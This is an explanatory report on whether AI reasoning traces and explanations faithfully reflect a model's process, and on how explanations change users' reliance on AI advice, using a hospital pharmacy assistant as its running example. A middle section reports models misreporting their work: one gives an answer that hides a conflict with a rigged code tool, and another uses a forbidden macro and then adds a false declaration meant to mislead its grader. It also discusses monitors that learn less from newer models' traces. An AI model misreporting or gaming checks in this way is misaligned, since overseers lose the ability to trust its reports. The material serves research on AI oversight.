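Asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and answered "No". Asked the reverse, it often answered "No" again, reasoning that places on different continents aren't south of each other in any meaningful sense. In 200 attempts at each question, it answered "No" to the first 99% of the time and to the second 63% of the time. Each trace looks reasonable to someone who doesn't see the other.

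More often, the models changed the facts, for example by giving the same film two different release dates. That may not be unfaithful, because the wording of a question could affect which date the model recalls. The trace would then accurately reflect a mistaken belief. Arcuschin and colleagues concede this, but report that in a typical model, 18% of the unfaithful pairs used the same facts with a different argument, which faulty recall can't explain. They could also partly predict which answer a model would favor from its activations before it began to reason. Even so, counting only that 18% would cut a typical model's rate of unfaithfulness by about four fifths.

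The lowest rates are also hard to interpret because the researchers estimate that about 2% of the pairs remained ambiguous after filtering. A much longer reasoning budget made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly worse. It sometimes declined to answer for lack of information with the short budget, but invented reasons for "Yes" or "No" with the long one.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave six models 215 problems from the Putnam, a very hard American university mathematics competition, and searched the correct solutions for plainly illogical steps presented as sound in the trace. In one solution, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried a single set of numbers for n = 2, found that it failed, and wrote that after "careful examination" there were no solutions for any n from 2 upwards. The strongest models classified their own bad steps as illogical when shown them in a new chat. Models with a reasoning mode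 took such shortcuts about 17 percentage points less often than those without, but still took some.

Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that a reasoning trace is more useful for discounting an answer than for certifying one. A visible mistake in the trace is a good reason to doubt the advice, but not finding one is weak evidence that the advice is right.

The pharmacy can easily use the reversed questions too. It could ask, "May this patient take 40 mg of simvastatin with amlodipine?" and, in a separate session, "Must this patient avoid 40 mg of simvastatin with amlodipine?" If both replies are "Yes", at least one is wrong, however good the explanations sound. The test needs no answer key, so staff can run it on thousands of drug pairs and send the contradictions to a pharmacist.

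### When the model can't do without its trace

METR accepts that models leave things out of their reasoning traces but thinks people draw the wrong conclusion from this. It treats the trace as a scratchpad. If a clue states that the answer is A, the model can use it without writing anything, so there is little reason to expect the trace to mention it. But if using the clue takes several steps, the model has to do them somewhere, and some of them should appear in the trace.

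METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty to test this. One was an email saying that the answer was 4 more than the solution to a brainteaser. For each clue, METR estimated how likely the model was to work it out without a trace. The estimate was at least 99% for the three clues it had copied from Anthropic's earlier test. METR then collected 21,272 runs in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 or Alibaba's Qwen3 235B used a clue that it couldn't work out without a trace. The trace arguably left out both the steps for working out the clue and any mention of it in only three of these runs, and those three may have been labelling errors.

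Another model, given only the maths question, the trace and the answer, correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that had used a clue and 96.2% of those that hadn't. It did almost as well on trivial clues. An expert reader can therefore often detect an influence that isn't mentioned in the trace, for example because the trace contains too little mathematics to reach the solution.

These figures are impressive, but they come from maths problems with an unnatural prompt that pushed the models to use the clues. They also use a generous definition, which METR calls relaxed faithfulness, under which a trace passes if it acknowledges the clue or shows every major step. In METR's illustration, the clue is "7 + 8 × 2" and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7, which passes because all the arithmetic is there. Strict faithfulness requires the trace to acknowledge the clue,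 and the models often failed that test even on hard clues.

Such a trace would be enough for a developer looking for suspicious behaviour but not for a pharmacist, because the invented dream hides where the answer came from. If the assistant approved a dose on Dr Lee's word, the pharmacist needs to know that.

Whether a trace is faithful also depends on the kind of question. Calculating a dose from age, weight and kidney function takes several steps, and METR's result suggests that the trace would show them if the model needed it to do the calculation. But a capable model can simply recall whether simvastatin and clarithromycin interact. Much everyday advice also requires only recall, so METR's reassuring result doesn't apply to it.

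METR's result may also apply to fewer tasks each year. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that a monitor can learn less from the trace of GPT-6 Astra than from that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither finding measures how often traces are faithful, but both suggest that models can do a growing share of tasks without a trace. METR's experiment used models from 2025 and would need to be repeated on these newer ones.

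#### What should count as faithful

Part of this dispute is about what "faithful" means. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replies to critics that a trace can be incomplete without being unfaithful, and attributes some of the failures in hint tests to incompleteness. Any account of a computation with billions of numbers has to leave most of it out. Arcuschin and colleagues summarise a related complaint from the blog post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, that other methods of explaining models have similar trouble with faithfulness and express much less. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites a more radical view, that a trace stores intermediate results and was never a message to a reader.

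That last view may well be right about what traces are, but it does not justify a product displaying one under the heading "Why I recommend this".

A specification can avoid the argument by listing the influences that an explanation must not omit. For the pharmacy, the list might include an opinion the user expressed, an instruction to favour the supplier's products, and a failed search for the relevant guidance. Staff introduce each one in turn, keep the cases where it changes the answer, and require the displayed explanation to mention it in, say, 95% of them. An assistant that misses the target can still be useful, but its screen should label the text "supporting information" rather than the assistant's reasons, although users may not notice the difference.

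### Comparing the explanation with the model's internal activity

All the tests so far infer the model's process from its behaviour. Interpretability research examines the model's activations, which can be used to measure when it has settled on its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites research finding that models often keep writing apparent deliberation long after that point, so a reader could see a model appear to weigh both sides when it has already settled on an answer.

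*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool that translates activations into ordinary text. It uses two further copies of the model. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction.

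The translation tool helped catch a false account in tests of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. A user gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model replied 491 without mentioning the conflict, so a reader would have assumed the code tool had produced that figure. The translations suggested the model had worked out 491 before calling the code tool and then gone back to its own answer. A separate method, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output, supported this.

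The answer happened to be right, but the reply was misleading in the same way as citing a page the model never used.

In another case, an early Claude Mythos model used a macro, a kind of programming shortcut, after being told not to. It then added a line to its code declaring that it had used none. A reader could have caught this lie by checking the code, but the model's written output gave no sign of the motive. The only evidence of that came from the translations of its activations, which described the line as a way to mislead whoever graded the work.

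The translations are also explanations, and they can be false. *how robust are natural language autoencoders* points out that the training rewards reconstruction and doesn't require the translation to be accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the tool made false claims about the input at a substantial rate, which training didn't reduce. For example, given a text about Korean historical records, it named a particular chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims were more reliable when they concerned general themes rather than details, or when they recurred over several neighbouring tokens. Researchers can check claims about the input against the input, but they have no such check for claims about what the model was "thinking", which are the ones that matter for testing faithfulness.

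Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) advises reading the tool's explanations for themes and confirming them by other means. It also reports a trial in which AI auditors had to find the hidden motive that researchers had trained into a small model. Without access to the training data, the auditors succeeded in only 12–15% of attempts with the tool and less than 3% without it. The method also takes a lot of computation, because the tool writes hundreds of tokens for every activation.

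In December 2026, Lindsey said that Anthropic's interpretability team had found it difficult to explain models completely and had shifted to safety work likely to produce results within about 18 months. Anthropic now runs monitors based partly on translating activations, but the team doesn't consider them dependable enough to be the main safeguard. Anthropic is this cautious even with full access to Claude, so a hospital shouldn't accept "we checked the model's internals" as proof that an explanation is faithful.

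The pharmacy could in principle use the tool on Qwen3-14B, since Anthropic has released the code and ready-made translators for several open models. It would need a translator trained for its own model and someone who knows how to read the output. It would make sense to use the tool to find possible influences on the assistant's answers, which staff could then test. If the translations repeatedly mention the prescriber's seniority when the assistant approves a dose, staff can remove the prescriber's title from the question and see whether the answer changes.

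## What explanations and reasoning traces do to users' decisions

Many users assume that an AI's explanation is faithful, so it can change their decisions whether or not it is. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. Nine thought its replies described, at least roughly, how it had reached its answers.

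In most experiments, explanations led people to follow AI advice more often, including when it was wrong. They helped people reject wrong advice mainly when the error was easy to see from the explanation.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim, who also led the experiment on hedges, first studied those 16 people to find out what made them trust or doubt an answer. ChatGPT's first answer was right in 34 of 48 tasks, and people agreed with it in 33 of those. It was wrong in 13, and people still agreed with it in 9 of those. The researchers then suggested follow-up prompts, such as "Explain why your answer may be wrong". People changed their answers in only 3 of 47 tasks after using such prompts, but their confidence rose in 19 and fell in 8. They became more doubtful when ChatGPT contradicted itself or its sources didn't hold up.

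The main experiment tested these features on 308 American adults. Each person answered eight hard two-option factual questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Some of Theta's answers came with a paragraph of explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. People could open the links but weren't supposed to search the web themselves.

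| What came with the answer | People correct when the AI was right | People correct when the AI was wrong | Confidence when the AI was wrong (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 4.92 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 5.47 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 5.43 |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 5.61 |

Explanations made people more likely to choose the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, while sources made them more likely to choose right answers and less likely to choose wrong ones. People's accuracy was low whenever the AI was wrong, partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot test got wrong.

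Explanations also made people less likely to ask follow-up questions. When a wrong answer had no sources, 27.6% of people wrote a follow-up question if it had an explanation, compared with 65.3% if it didn't. Explanations had no significant effect on the time people took. When there was no explanation, sources added about 11 seconds to the time people took with right answers and 30 seconds with wrong ones, perhaps because people stopped to resolve a conflict between the answer and the link.

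Adding an explanation to an answer that already had sources raised users' accuracy by 6.5 points when the answer was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when the answer was wrong. By the same calculation as for hedges, adding an explanation raises average accuracy if the AI is right more than 57% of the time, though a pharmacy should again set a higher threshold.

The benefit of sources also depends on their quality. The links in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, unlike many citations in real AI advice. People opened a link in only 26% of cases, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't, though this may be because careful people are more likely to open links.

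Three of the 12 explanations that ChatGPT wrote for wrong answers contradicted themselves by accident. One supported the answer "yes" to whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. Because only three questions had contradictory explanations, the difference may partly reflect the questions themselves. It is still worrying that people usually accepted answers that the accompanying explanations disproved.

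### What earlier experiments found

Researchers had seen the same pattern before chatbots became common. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) gave people an AI about as accurate as they were on three sets of tasks. The AI's advice improved people's results, but adding explanations brought no further improvement. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

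Expertise doesn't reliably prevent this. In a 2023 trial by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians diagnosed written cases with help from an AI that was sometimes systematically biased. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), the biased advice lowered their accuracy, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect.

Explanations used to be an extra feature, such as highlighting on an image, but chatbots now normally write them without being asked. AI advisers are also now often more accurate than the people they advise, so an explanation that merely persuades people to follow the advice can still make their decisions more accurate on average.

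In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to the AI's advice raised the share of appropriate decisions from 61.8% to 63.9%, because people followed the AI more often and it was right 75% of the time. They did not get better at telling right advice from wrong. Such a gain can mislead a buyer, so a supplier that reports higher accuracy with explanations should also report how often users rejected wrong advice.

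### What users do with a reasoning trace

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested reasoning traces on people who couldn't easily check the answer. They split 125 high-school graduates into five groups of 25 and gave them eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from DeepSeek-R1. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each one they judged correctly.

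| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, reasoning traces raised people's acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left their acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. Only one-sided arguments made people accept more wrong answers, and the increase was under 4 points. These figures don't fully support the paper's conclusion that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people regardless of whether the answer is right.

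Giving arguments on both sides looks best for a pharmacy, where accepting a wrong answer is the worse mistake. But each acceptance rate comes from only about 100 judgements, so a difference of seven points could easily be due to chance.

In 83.0% of cases, participants said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the reasoning trace. But a different model had written that argument after seeing DeepSeek-R1's answer, so it couldn't have described how DeepSeek-R1 reached the answer. Asking users whether an explanation is helpful is therefore a poor way to choose one.

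An unconvincing trace may be more useful than a convincing one. Participants accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they found it unhelpful, but their judgments were correct 55.8% of the time in the first case and 66.7% in the second. This fits Arcuschin and colleagues' advice to use a trace to discount an answer, not to certify it.

#### When the user knows something the AI doesn't

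Users may know something relevant that an AI doesn't. For example, a pharmacist may know that a patient has complained of muscle pain that isn't in the record. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested a similar situation by having 752 people screen invented job applicants. In the first 20 rounds, participants and the AI both saw ratings for education and experience. In the next 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, and the researchers told them that the AI didn't have it. Participants made a decision, saw the AI's recommendation and decided again.

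| Reasoning shown | Agreed with the AI in rounds 21–40 | Gain in accuracy from the extra rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

People who saw the reasoning made less use of information only they had. The effect is small, and part of it may come from a higher starting point, since showing the reasoning slightly improved accuracy in the first 20 rounds. Still, an accuracy test won't detect this drawback if the AI and the user have the same information. The reasoning appeared word by word to make people read it, so the experiment doesn't measure how many would have read it otherwise.

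#### Trust without any evidence

A visible "thinking" message can increase trust even if it contains nothing to check. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a habit or a difficult feeling with a chatbot. For one group, the chatbot first displayed a message about its aims, such as relying on "evidence-based strategies", without naming any evidence. People associated these messages with trustworthiness and competence, although every group's advice was generated in the same way. The study measured people's impressions but did not measure the quality of their decisions.

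In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 489,283 exchanges from real chatbot conversations. When an answer contained a claim that users could check, they asked for support or disputed it in 28.7% of replies. In conversations where people were looking for information, a visible reasoning trace was associated more with disputing the answer than with asking for support. This is only a correlation, and it's impossible to tell from the records whether the users were right.

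### Whether length or fluency drives the effect

Length doesn't seem to be the main cause of over-reliance. In Chen and colleagues' study, people agreed with the AI about equally often whether they saw the brief version, with one line of reasoning, or the extensive version, with three. Steyvers and colleagues, however, found that people trusted long explanations more than short ones. The two results are compatible if most of the effect comes from showing any reasoning, and extra text adds a little more trust in some settings. Shortening an explanation is therefore unlikely to prevent over-reliance.

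The evidence on fluency is weaker, because none of these experiments varied the style of an explanation while keeping its content the same. The closest comparison is between the polished argument and the raw trace in Palod and colleagues' study. People rated the polished argument as far more helpful, but they accepted right answers about equally often with either. They accepted wrong answers only slightly more often with the polished argument. Fluency probably affects how people rate an explanation more than what they decide.

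The content of an explanation seems to matter more. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, and possibly when it included the case against the answer. Both kinds of explanation give readers a reason to doubt the answer, so they don't have to find one themselves.

### The cost of checking

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh effort against the risk of being wrong when deciding whether to check an answer. An explanation therefore reduces their over-reliance if it makes checking much easier than solving the problem themselves.

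A simple formula captures the idea. Checking is worthwhile when:

d × (1 − a) × L > c

Here a is the chance that the AI is right, d is the share of wrong answers that the check catches, L is the cost of acting on a wrong answer and c is the cost of the check. The formula does not account for false alarms.

Suppose the pharmacy assistant is right 95% of the time. Looking up both medicines takes three minutes and catches every error, so it makes sense if preventing an error is worth more than 3 ÷ 0.05 = 60 minutes of the pharmacist's time. Reading a quoted dose limit takes ten seconds and catches 80% of errors, so it makes sense if preventing an error is worth more than 10 ÷ (0.8 × 0.05) = 250 seconds, or about four minutes. Preventing harm to a patient is worth far more than either, but the pharmacist notices the queue immediately and may never hear about the harm. The formula also suggests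 that people will check less as advisers improve, because each check is less likely to catch an error.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with 731 people who had to choose which of four exits was correct in each maze, with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time.

- A highlighted route to the AI's exit reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes. It made no clear difference in small or medium ones, although the researchers had expected it to help in the medium ones.
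- Written directions, such as "left, left, up, right", were no better than no explanation, because people had to trace them through the maze.
- Over-reliance fell when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of 1 cent.
- When the route turned blue after breaking through a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it followed the AI's wrong answers.

This explains why many earlier experiments found no benefit, since checking their explanations often took about as much effort as doing the task. But mazes are an unusually favourable case, because users can easily see when a route crosses a wall. They can't tell that a dose limit is false just by reading it.

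### Results that fit the account, and results that don't

On this account, people should check more when the evidence is close at hand. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI's verdicts on eight news claims, with two evidence documents available in the same window. Most participants (64%) opened both documents for every claim. Participants used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong, and adding a written explanation made no significant difference to either figure.

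Over-reliance was much lower than in Kim and colleagues' experiment, but the evidence may not be the only reason. Warren and colleagues let people choose "do more research" instead of giving an answer, whereas Kim and colleagues required an answer. People who were given an explanation still read less. Of that group, 55–57% opened every document, compared with 83% of people without an explanation. Reading less did no measurable harm here, but it could if the explanation left out the one document that contradicted it.

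Real chatbots rarely make checking so easy. Biswas and Lin found that 31.9% of answers with checkable claims appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. Some links may have been lost from the records.

Other results are harder to reconcile with the account. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, anyone who compared the two population figures could have rejected the answer about Brazil, yet most people accepted answers with such contradictions. Perhaps they didn't read the explanation closely, in which case even a few seconds of reading was too much effort. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that matches claims in an AI's answer to evidence from research papers. The 26 people who used it trusted the AI less but didn't rely on it significantly less. The researchers suggest that learning the interface may have taken too much effort in the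 time available.

That is plausible, but the account can attribute almost any failure to some hidden effort unless researchers measure the effort separately. The maze experiments avoided this problem by changing the difficulty directly.

Chen and colleagues' result points to a separate effect, in which an explanation persuades people even when they already know of a good reason to doubt it. The researchers had told participants that the AI lacked the personality rating, so discovering this took no effort. The AI's reasoning still drew them towards its recommendation.

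An easy check can also give the wrong result, as it did for the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study when a citation seemed to support a wrong answer. In the formula, both c and d were low. Making an explanation easy to check is therefore not enough, because it also has to look different when the answer is wrong.

### The pharmacy answer with two explanations

Suppose the assistant wrongly approves 40 mg of simvastatin for a patient who takes amlodipine.

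| | Explanation that only persuades | Explanation that the pharmacist can check |
|---|---|---|
| Text on the screen | "Yes. Amlodipine has only a weak effect on the enzyme that clears simvastatin, so this dose remains suitable." | "Yes. Dose entered: 40 mg. Maximum with amlodipine: 20 mg (UK guidance, sentence shown below)." |
| How to catch the error | Look up the limit, as if there were no explanation | Compare two numbers |
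| What would change if the dose were a safe 20 mg | Nothing | The first number would be within the limit |

The persuasive explanation uses plausible pharmacology and might be faithful. But it would read the same for a safe dose, so it can't help the pharmacist tell a right answer from a wrong one. The other explanation lets the pharmacist see the error, just as someone can see that a route crosses a wall.

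This works only if the software takes the dose from the patient's record and the limit from the retrieved guidance. If the model writes these numbers, it may produce a false limit that matches its answer. The software should also compare the two numbers and block the "Yes", because about 70% of participants in Kim and colleagues' study went along with answers that the accompanying explanations contradicted.

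The pharmacist then has to settle the questions that the software can't, such as whether muscle pain is a reason to stop the statin. For these, the screen could give the main argument on each side and list the information the assistant lacked, such as "Muscle symptoms: not recorded". Chen and colleagues' result suggests that a general notice about missing information won't be enough. A safer design would require the pharmacist to enter the missing fact before the assistant gives its advice.

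## Testing the disclosures on users

Before release, the hospital should test the complete screen with its own pharmacists. Results from other settings suggest which designs are promising, but they vary too much between tasks to replace a local test. The test can use past prescriptions with known answers, so no patient is at risk.

### Setting up the trial

Staff first draw cases from the questions pharmacists ask, including hard ones. Two pharmacists then agree on the right answer to each before seeing the assistant's reply. Where several answers are acceptable, experts can score them all. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), five specialists rated every possible treatment for each case before 228 American critical-care physicians took part.

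The hospital saves the assistant's replies in advance, so every participant sees the same advice, and includes wrong answers as often as they normally occur. If errors are rare, it can add more and reweight the results, but participants may then become warier than they would be at work.

The participants should be the people who will use the product. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found that 20 used novices and 7 only simulated the AI. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathology experts gave AI advice more weight under time pressure, so pharmacists in the test should get about as much time per case as they do at the counter.

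They also need the option of referring a question to the duty pharmacist, because a trial that forces everyone to answer would miss whether AI advice makes people less willing to decline. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people declined to answer 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% with it. When money depended on their answers, people with AI advice declined 7% of the time.

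Software then randomly assigns participants to see either the full screen or the same advice without disclosures. Comparing these two groups measures only the combined effect of the disclosures. To find out which disclosure is responsible for a result, the hospital needs an additional group for each disclosure it tests, which sees the full screen with only that disclosure removed.

A third comparison comes from the one random case per physician on which Sivaraman and colleagues hid the advice. Physicians chose the best treatment 47.1% of the time without advice and 56.3% of the time with a single recommendation on the screen, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Always following that recommendation would have led them to the best treatment 31.8% of the time.

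The comprehension check comes after the last case. It might ask what "4 in 10 answers with this warning were wrong" means, or whose products the assistant favours. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) instead made people pick out, before each final decision, the features the AI had highlighted. That ensures people read the explanation carefully, but it can't show whether they would have read it unprompted.

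Throughout, the software logs what each person opens, for how long, and exactly what they decide. Recording only "accepted" or "rejected" is too crude, because physicians in Sivaraman and colleagues' study often changed a poor recommendation into a similar but better treatment. A pharmacist might likewise keep the simvastatin but cut the dose. The viewing times also help show whether users can review the basis for a recommendation, as the FDA's exemption requires. Low opening rates count against a disclosure only if the people in the trial are its intended readers, which was the point in dispute over ONC's model cards.

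A separate session can test whether staff would notice a fault. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* describes an experiment that lowered the AI's reliability from 90% to 0% in stages.

### When over-reliance falls but accuracy doesn't rise

In this invented example, the assistant advises on 1,000 choices between two options, such as whether to dispense, and is right about 800. The hospital compares decisions made with and without a confidence display.

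| | Without the display | With the display |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 720 of 800 (90%) | 672 of 800 (84%) |
| Wrong advice followed | 160 of 200 (80%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Correct decisions | 720 + 40 = 760 (76.0%) | 672 + 80 = 752 (75.2%) |
| Cost, if following wrong advice costs 5 and rejecting right advice costs 1 | 160 × 5 + 80 = 880 | 120 × 5 + 128 = 728 |

The display prevents 40 cases of over-reliance but causes 48 of under-reliance, so it slightly lowers accuracy. Weighting the errors by the harm they do reverses that result. The display is worth having whenever following wrong advice does more than 48 ÷ 40 = 1.2 times as much harm as rejecting right advice. The hospital has to choose its harm ratio before it sees the results, or it could pick one that gives the answer it wants.

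Neither group is as accurate as the assistant alone, which would be right 80% of the time. But always following the assistant would cost 1,000 and always rejecting it would cost 800, and only the group with the display has a lower cost than either rule.

The example also shows why the error rate must be realistic. If half of the advice were wrong and people followed it at the same rates, accuracy would rise from 55% to 62%, and the display would look like a clear improvement.

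### How many decisions the trial needs

A standard formula gives the number of decisions per group for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates in the two groups. For the fall in over-reliance from 80% to 60%, n is about 80 wrong-advice decisions per group. One answer in five is wrong, so each group must make about 400 decisions in all. Detecting the drop in right advice followed, from 90% to 84%, takes about 490 right-advice decisions per group. Detecting the accuracy difference of 0.8 points takes about 45,000 decisions per group, or 2,250 pharmacists with 20 cases each. No hospital can run a trial that large, so a hospital should measure the two kinds of reliance separately and calculate accuracy and cost from them.

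The formula assumes independent decisions, but a pharmacist who trusts the AI will tend to follow all its advice. Multiplying n by 1 + (m − 1) × r allows for this, where m is the number of relevant decisions per person and r is the correlation between them. If each person sees four wrong answers and the correlation is 0.2, each group needs 128 decisions instead of 80, which takes 32 people. On the same assumptions, detecting the fall in total cost takes about 67 people per group.

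Published trials don't always plan for this. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of AI help with diagnosis, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) calculated that they needed 225 cases, but not how many clinicians those should come from. They collected 254 cases from 70 clinicians, and their main analysis did allow for differences between clinicians.

A trial that finds no significant harm may have been too small to detect it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people correctly overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. The difference wasn't significant, but the margin of error included a fall of almost a third in the odds of overriding. The hospital should decide beforehand how large a fall it could tolerate, then require the results to rule out a larger one.

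### Measures of appropriate reliance

The rates in the 1,000-case example don't show what people would have decided alone. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposed two measures that compare people's answers before and after the advice, and Chanda and colleagues calculated both for physicians. For cases where the advice was right, relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of wrong first answers that people corrected. For cases where the advice was wrong, relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of right first answers that they kept.

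Schemmer and colleagues tried these measures on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised RAIR from 29.6% to 38.9%, while RSR hardly changed (71.9% and 69.5%). The AI was normally 86% accurate, but the researchers chose reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. People working alone were right about 55% of the time, so if the AI had been as accurate as usual, they would have done far better by always accepting its advice.

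Tests should report both relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR). In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that used examples raised RAIR but lowered RSR. A supplier could report the rise in RAIR and leave out the fall in RSR.

Measuring RAIR and RSR requires asking users for a first answer before they see the advice. This makes them think first, which can itself reduce over-reliance. If the finished assistant won't ask for a first answer, the trial will probably overstate how careful its users will be. Withholding advice in a few randomly chosen cases avoids this problem, but it shows only what people decide alone on average, not in each case.

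Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, distinguish following the AI too often or too rarely from following it in the wrong cases. RAIR and RSR mix these two problems together. Suppose pharmacists working alone get 700 of 1,000 two-choice questions right, while the assistant gets 800 right. They disagree on 300 questions, and the assistant is right on 200 of those.

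- The baseline is the better of the two alone, here 800.
- The benchmark is the best anyone could do by choosing between the two answers case by case. If the available information always reveals which is right, that is 900.
- The pharmacists follow the assistant in 240 disagreements, rightly in 170 and wrongly in 70, and finish with 800.
- Someone who also followed it 240 times, but in the best cases, would get 860.

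Of the 100 correct answers lost against the benchmark, 40 were lost by following the assistant too often (reliance loss) and 60 by following it in the wrong cases (discrimination loss). The calculation can weight errors by their seriousness instead of counting correct answers, so it can include the hospital's five-to-one ratio.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed the law-exam questions from Bansal and colleagues' experiment and found that people relied on the AI too much, but that this did little harm. Most of the loss came from following it in the wrong cases, so a general warning to trust the AI less would hardly have helped them.

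Questionnaires are a poor substitute for these measures. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people's ratings of how much they relied on the AI explained only 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice.

### What to expect from people working with AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the best baseline for a local trial. It is a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

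How well people and AI did together depended heavily on which was better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both. In one experiment on identifying birds, the AI scored 73%, people 81% and the two together 90%. When the AI was better, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone. In identifying fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73%, people 55% and the two together 69%.

An update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026), found the same pattern with generative AI. The researchers used AI agents to find, read and code the studies, which yielded 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35. The second figure is based on only 171 results because few experiments tested the AI alone. The researchers checked only 30 papers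 at each stage, so some coding errors probably remain.

Studies in which the AI gave explanations showed larger gains over people working alone than studies without explanations. The two groups of studies may also have differed in other ways, so the explanations may not have caused the larger gains. Even if they did, people may not have become better at spotting errors, because explanations that merely persuade can also raise scores.

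In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) argue that such averages are too pessimistic because most experiments give people no chance to learn. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that the typical study was a single session with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. When people received explanations but no feedback, people and AI together scored 0.31 standard deviations below the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they scored 0.30 above it, though that estimate rests on 24 results and the true effect could plausibly be zero. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally.

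This is a reason for the pharmacy to give staff graded practice cases during training. But the trial shouldn't reveal the right answer after each case unless staff will also get that feedback at work.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Some measures, called cognitive forcing functions, change what people do instead of giving them more to read. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them on 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to find and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. Some had to choose before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and others saw it only if they clicked a button.

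When the AI identified the wrong ingredient, people in these groups followed it in 48% of their choices, compared with 64% when the suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. The three methods worked about equally well. But accuracy across all the meals was almost the same, 57% compared with 56%, much as in the 1,000-case example. When the AI was wrong, people who had to think first still found the right ingredient only 27% of the time, compared with 49% for people with no AI.

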